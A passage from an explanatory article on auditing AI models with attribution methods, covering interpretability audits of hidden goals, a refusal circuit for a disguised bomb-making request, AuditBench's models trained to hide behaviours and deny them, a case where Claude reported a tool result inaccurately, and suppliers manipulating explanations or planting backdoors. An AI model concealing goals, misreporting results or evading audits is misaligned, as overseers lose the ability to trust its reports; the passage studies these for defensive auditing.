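The soup answer shows that suppressing features can flip an answer even when they contributed only modestly to it. In its graph, the path through these features was weak, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features. Suppression can still have a large effect because, in these experiments, it can mean forcing a feature well below zero. If a feature has an activity of 1 and its effect is linear, setting it to −2 changes the output three times as much as switching it off would.

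The audit was also easier than a real one. The researchers knew about the hidden goal and had trained the replacement model on texts that included the invented documents describing the flaws. Someone checking a supplier's model would not have those documents, so the dictionary might contain no feature for the goal.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. This limited the analysis of a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, which Claude began to answer before refusing at the start of the second sentence. In the graph, features that mark a new sentence led to the word "However", which opened the refusal. When the researchers set those features to zero and held attention fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they set the features to zero and let the attention patterns change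 as they normally would, the model kept complying. The features were apparently essential to the refusal itself, through an effect on attention that the graph left out.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should change an auditor's opinion only slightly. Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on smaller models, according to an overview introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The overview also says that each graph describes one prompt, not a general procedure, and that error terms often block the path an investigator wants to follow. Anyone can now run the method on some open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library on PyPI that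 also includes the interventions.

### Attribution beside other audit tools

Anthropic used an attribution graph in 2026 while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a software tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised the question of whether the model was lying. In the graph, the tool's result pushed towards 492, but a stronger path led to 491 from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the model had relied on its earlier calculation and was not trying to deceive.

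Other methods complicated this account. Anthropic applied an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words, to the text just after "491", and it described a deceptive response. When the researchers had Claude continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?". Anthropic thinks the number came from an innocent source but that the model then registered its report as false. This is plausible, but Anthropic describes no intervention to test it, such as suppressing the earlier calculation and checking whether the model then reported 492.

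A single case cannot show which tool is best. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, ending each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

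Tools that examined the models' internals did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent. None of the 13 sets included attribution. The autoencoder tool listed the most active features rather than those with the most effect on an answer, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing's results suggest that the difference matters. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, so a better list of features might not have led to better guesses. They have released their models, so others could add attribution to the comparison.

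For language models, attribution followed by intervention has mainly supported conclusions about what caused particular outputs, including causes inside the model that no heat map over the prompt could show. The steering and suppression results also support the conclusion that a model has a certain weakness, at least where researchers already had examples of the bad behaviour, but they do not show that anyone tampered with the model.

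## Assessing a model whose supplier may want to mislead the assessor

The researchers who pasted triggers onto photographs or suppressed features in language models wanted to know how those models worked. A supplier who sends a buyer heat maps with a model may instead want to sell it, and the maps help if they suggest, for example, that a malware detector relies on malicious behaviour rather than on an accidental pattern in its training data.

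*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the party that produces the explanation benefits if it is favourable. The paper's main example is a bank that must explain a refused loan to an applicant who may contest the decision. A buyer of a third-party model, as in the situation TrojAI simulated, often can't tell which setting applies.

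### Many explanations for one decision

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. Each attribution method is based on a different comparison, and many are reasonable. Whoever produces the explanation chooses the method, its settings and the baseline or reference data, and often the model too. The assessor has no correct explanation to compare with the one supplied. Sanity checks can rule out methods whose output doesn't depend on the model, but many plausible methods remain.

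To demonstrate this, they trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model used 12 features and was right 87 percent of the time. They then applied four methods to its prediction for one person. SHAP gave a high score to the person's age, while DiCE, which works with counterfactual examples, gave the highest score to capital gains.

They also varied the counterfactual, the model or the training labels:

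| Data | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records, 20 features | Counterfactuals for the same applicant | More than 100 for each applicant |
| German credit records | Boosted trees (76% accurate) and logistic regression (74%) | Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for the trees also worked for the regression |
| Diabetes records | Linear regression (71%) and a random forest (74%) | The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP scores could differ a lot even where they agreed |
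| Breast cancer records | A model trained on true labels (96%) and one trained on random labels (36%) | SHAP scores were hard to tell apart |

The comparisons of SHAP scores use bar charts for individual people, with no measure of similarity. The diabetes result does not show that any explanation was wrong, because two models can reach the same prediction from different features. The result still matters because a supplier with several equally accurate models can deliver the one with the most reassuring explanations. The breast cancer result is more worrying, although an assessor with some labelled test data would have noticed the difference in accuracy immediately.

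A supplier who can try many combinations of attribution method and settings has a good chance of finding one that gives a convenient result. Suppose each combination has a 10 percent chance of giving a low score to a feature the supplier wants to hide. If the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$.

The reference data can matter as much as the method. For a linear model, the usual form of SHAP gives feature $i$ the score

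$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the reference data. Suppose a bank's model is $F = m - 2g$, where $m$ is monthly income in thousands and $g$ is 1 for members of a group that the bank treats worse. An applicant from this group has an income of 3, and the average income is 4 in both the group and the whole population. If the reference data contain only members of the group, the average of $g$ is 1, so income scores −1 and group membership scores 0. If half of the people in the reference data belong to the group, both features score −1. Only the second explanation would alert the applicant to discrimination.

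Bordt and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine which of two such explanations is "more correct". This is true when the question is vague, such as how much each feature contributed. But both scores in the example correctly answer precise questions, one about other members of the group and one about applicants in general. Likewise, an assessor who can run an image classifier can measure exactly how far its score falls when a grey square covers a sticker. The supplier's main advantage is therefore that it can choose which question the explanation answers.

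### Checking explanations that the supplier provides

An assessor might try to check a supplier's explanations against the model's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many examples this takes. They treat an explanation as a region around an input and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. The assessor receives randomly drawn inputs with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how many of the rules are unacceptably inaccurate.

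Only inputs that fall inside a rule's region can test that rule. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the data, the assessor needs roughly $1/\lambda$ inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with far fewer inputs, any auditing procedure will have at least a one in three chance of giving a wrong estimate for some model and set of explanations.

These regions can be tiny. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either gets at least a sixth of the data in its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 20 features, $3^{1-d}$ is less than one in a billion.

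This is a serious obstacle for customers who pool the decisions they have received, but less so for an assessor who can choose the inputs, because the theorem assumes random ones. The assessor can generate inputs near the point in question, though it may be hard to make them realistic. The theorem also does not cover Shapley values, which do not come with a region.

Honest explanations can make an audit much quicker. *XAudit* (2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, and reports that a single query is enough for a linear classifier if the answer includes a counterfactual. The reason is geometric. If the classifier's boundary is $w \cdot x + b = 0$, the closest point to $x$ on it is

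$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

The step from $x$ to $x'$ is a multiple of the weights $w$, so it changes every feature except those with zero weight. But the auditor has to trust that $x'$ is the closest point. Running the model on a point just beyond $x'$ can confirm that the decision changes there, but cannot rule out a change closer to $x$.

Günther and colleagues point out that their results on uninformative explanations of complex models hold even when the provider has the best intentions. However, a rule guaranteed to have no exceptions, such as "everyone with an income above 4,000 and no missed payments gets the loan", is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth. If the rule holds for only 99 percent of the people it covers, it is uninformative about such trees, because the exceptions could include any finite set of people the assessor asks about.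 An assessor who relies on such a guarantee needs a proof of it, since spot checks could miss the exceptions.

### The view of Germany's security agency

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published similar doubts in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper for experts working out how to put the European Union's AI Act into practice. It concerns post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model's outputs and include the attribution methods in Captum. According to a summary in Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), the problems it raises include the manipulation of explanations and disagreement between different methods.

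BSI concludes that these limitations make it questionable whether anyone can use the methods securely and reliably in assessment procedures or digital consumer protection. It still considers them useful for making discoveries in research and improving models in industry. These uses are mostly cooperative, so BSI roughly agrees with Bordt and colleagues about where the methods are useful.

In a presentation that November, the agency still listed techniques that make AI systems explainable and transparent among the subjects it studies under the heading of assessment procedures (BSI, 2025). *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues at a Fraunhofer research institute and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, also treats weaknesses in explanation methods as a security problem in their own right.

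### Defences against misleading explanations

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, documents how people can manipulate both models and inputs to produce misleading explanations. It also reviews the defences.

An assessor can apply some defences against manipulated explanations without the supplier's help. One is to average the maps from several attribution methods. In one experiment, the average stayed close to the original map when an attack targeted only one of the methods. Averaging gives less protection if the methods are similar, because an attack on one gradient-based method can also affect others. SHAP and LIME test a model on altered copies of an input, and in experiments their explanations were harder to manipulate when researchers made these copies more realistic or discarded abnormal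 ones.

Other defences change how developers train the model, so that its explanations vary less between similar inputs. Some of these also made the model's predictions harder to attack, but they required more computation. They help an honest developer who expects attacks from outside, but do little for a buyer who distrusts the supplier, because the supplier does the training.

In 2023, Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against several threats, including backdoors that affect explanations and attacks specific to language. They also found no research on attackers who adapt to a defence.

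Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, then tested a defence against such backdoors that needs no retraining. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale an activation $z$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and variance stored during training, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and training also sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Kadir and colleagues found that these learned values helped to carry the backdoor. Their defence drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and recomputes the mean and variance from the inputs being processed.

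Across three types of attack, the defence reduced the success rate by about 99 percent and the error in the explanations, measured against those of an untouched model, by 91 percent. An earlier defence that smooths the network did much worse. With Grad-CAM and a related method, the median rank correlation between its maps and the original ones was below 0.3.

These are good results, but they come from small pictures and traffic signs, and many newer models do not use batch normalisation. The defence also changes the model, so maps of the repaired network may not describe the one the supplier delivered, and the buyer benefits fully only by using the repaired version.

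### When the assessor controls the procedure

Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner ignore the supplier's explanations and test the model directly. An examiner needs permission to run the model even to check whether an explanation fits it, and they argue that with this permission "the explanations are useless". To find out whether a bank's model discriminates, an examiner can run it on an independent set of applications and compare the decisions for different groups. Access to the source code and training data allows more powerful tests, but these require considerable staff and money.

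This advice works best when the examiner already knows what to test. In the horse pictures, nobody thought of removing the copyright tag until a heat map highlighted it. Attribution can therefore save an assessor a lot of searching. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, provided the examiner designs and runs them. They object to relying on the supplier's explanations, and that objection is convincing.

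To avoid relying on the supplier's attributions, an assessor has to compute them independently, which requires the model's weights or at least unlimited queries. The assessor also needs test data that the supplier did not select, and should choose the methods and baselines before seeing any maps. Otherwise an assessor who hopes to find a fault can try 20 combinations of method and baseline until one suggests a fault, just as a supplier can search for a favorable one. The assessor then has to test each suspicious region with an intervention and a control, and confirm that the tested model is the one the buyer will use.

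Even then, the supplier has built the model and may have prepared it for such an examination. This makes reassuring maps less valuable than they would be in a cooperative setting. Suppose 10 percent of models have a certain weakness, and maps look clean for 90 percent of sound models and 30 percent of weak ones. A clean set of maps then lowers the probability of the weakness from 10 percent to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 4\%.$$

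If suppliers of weak models can also make their maps look clean 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 10 percent and the assessor has learned nothing from the maps.

Evidence of a weakness from controlled experiments on new inputs does not depend on the supplier's honesty in this way, but it does not show whether the supplier planted the weakness.
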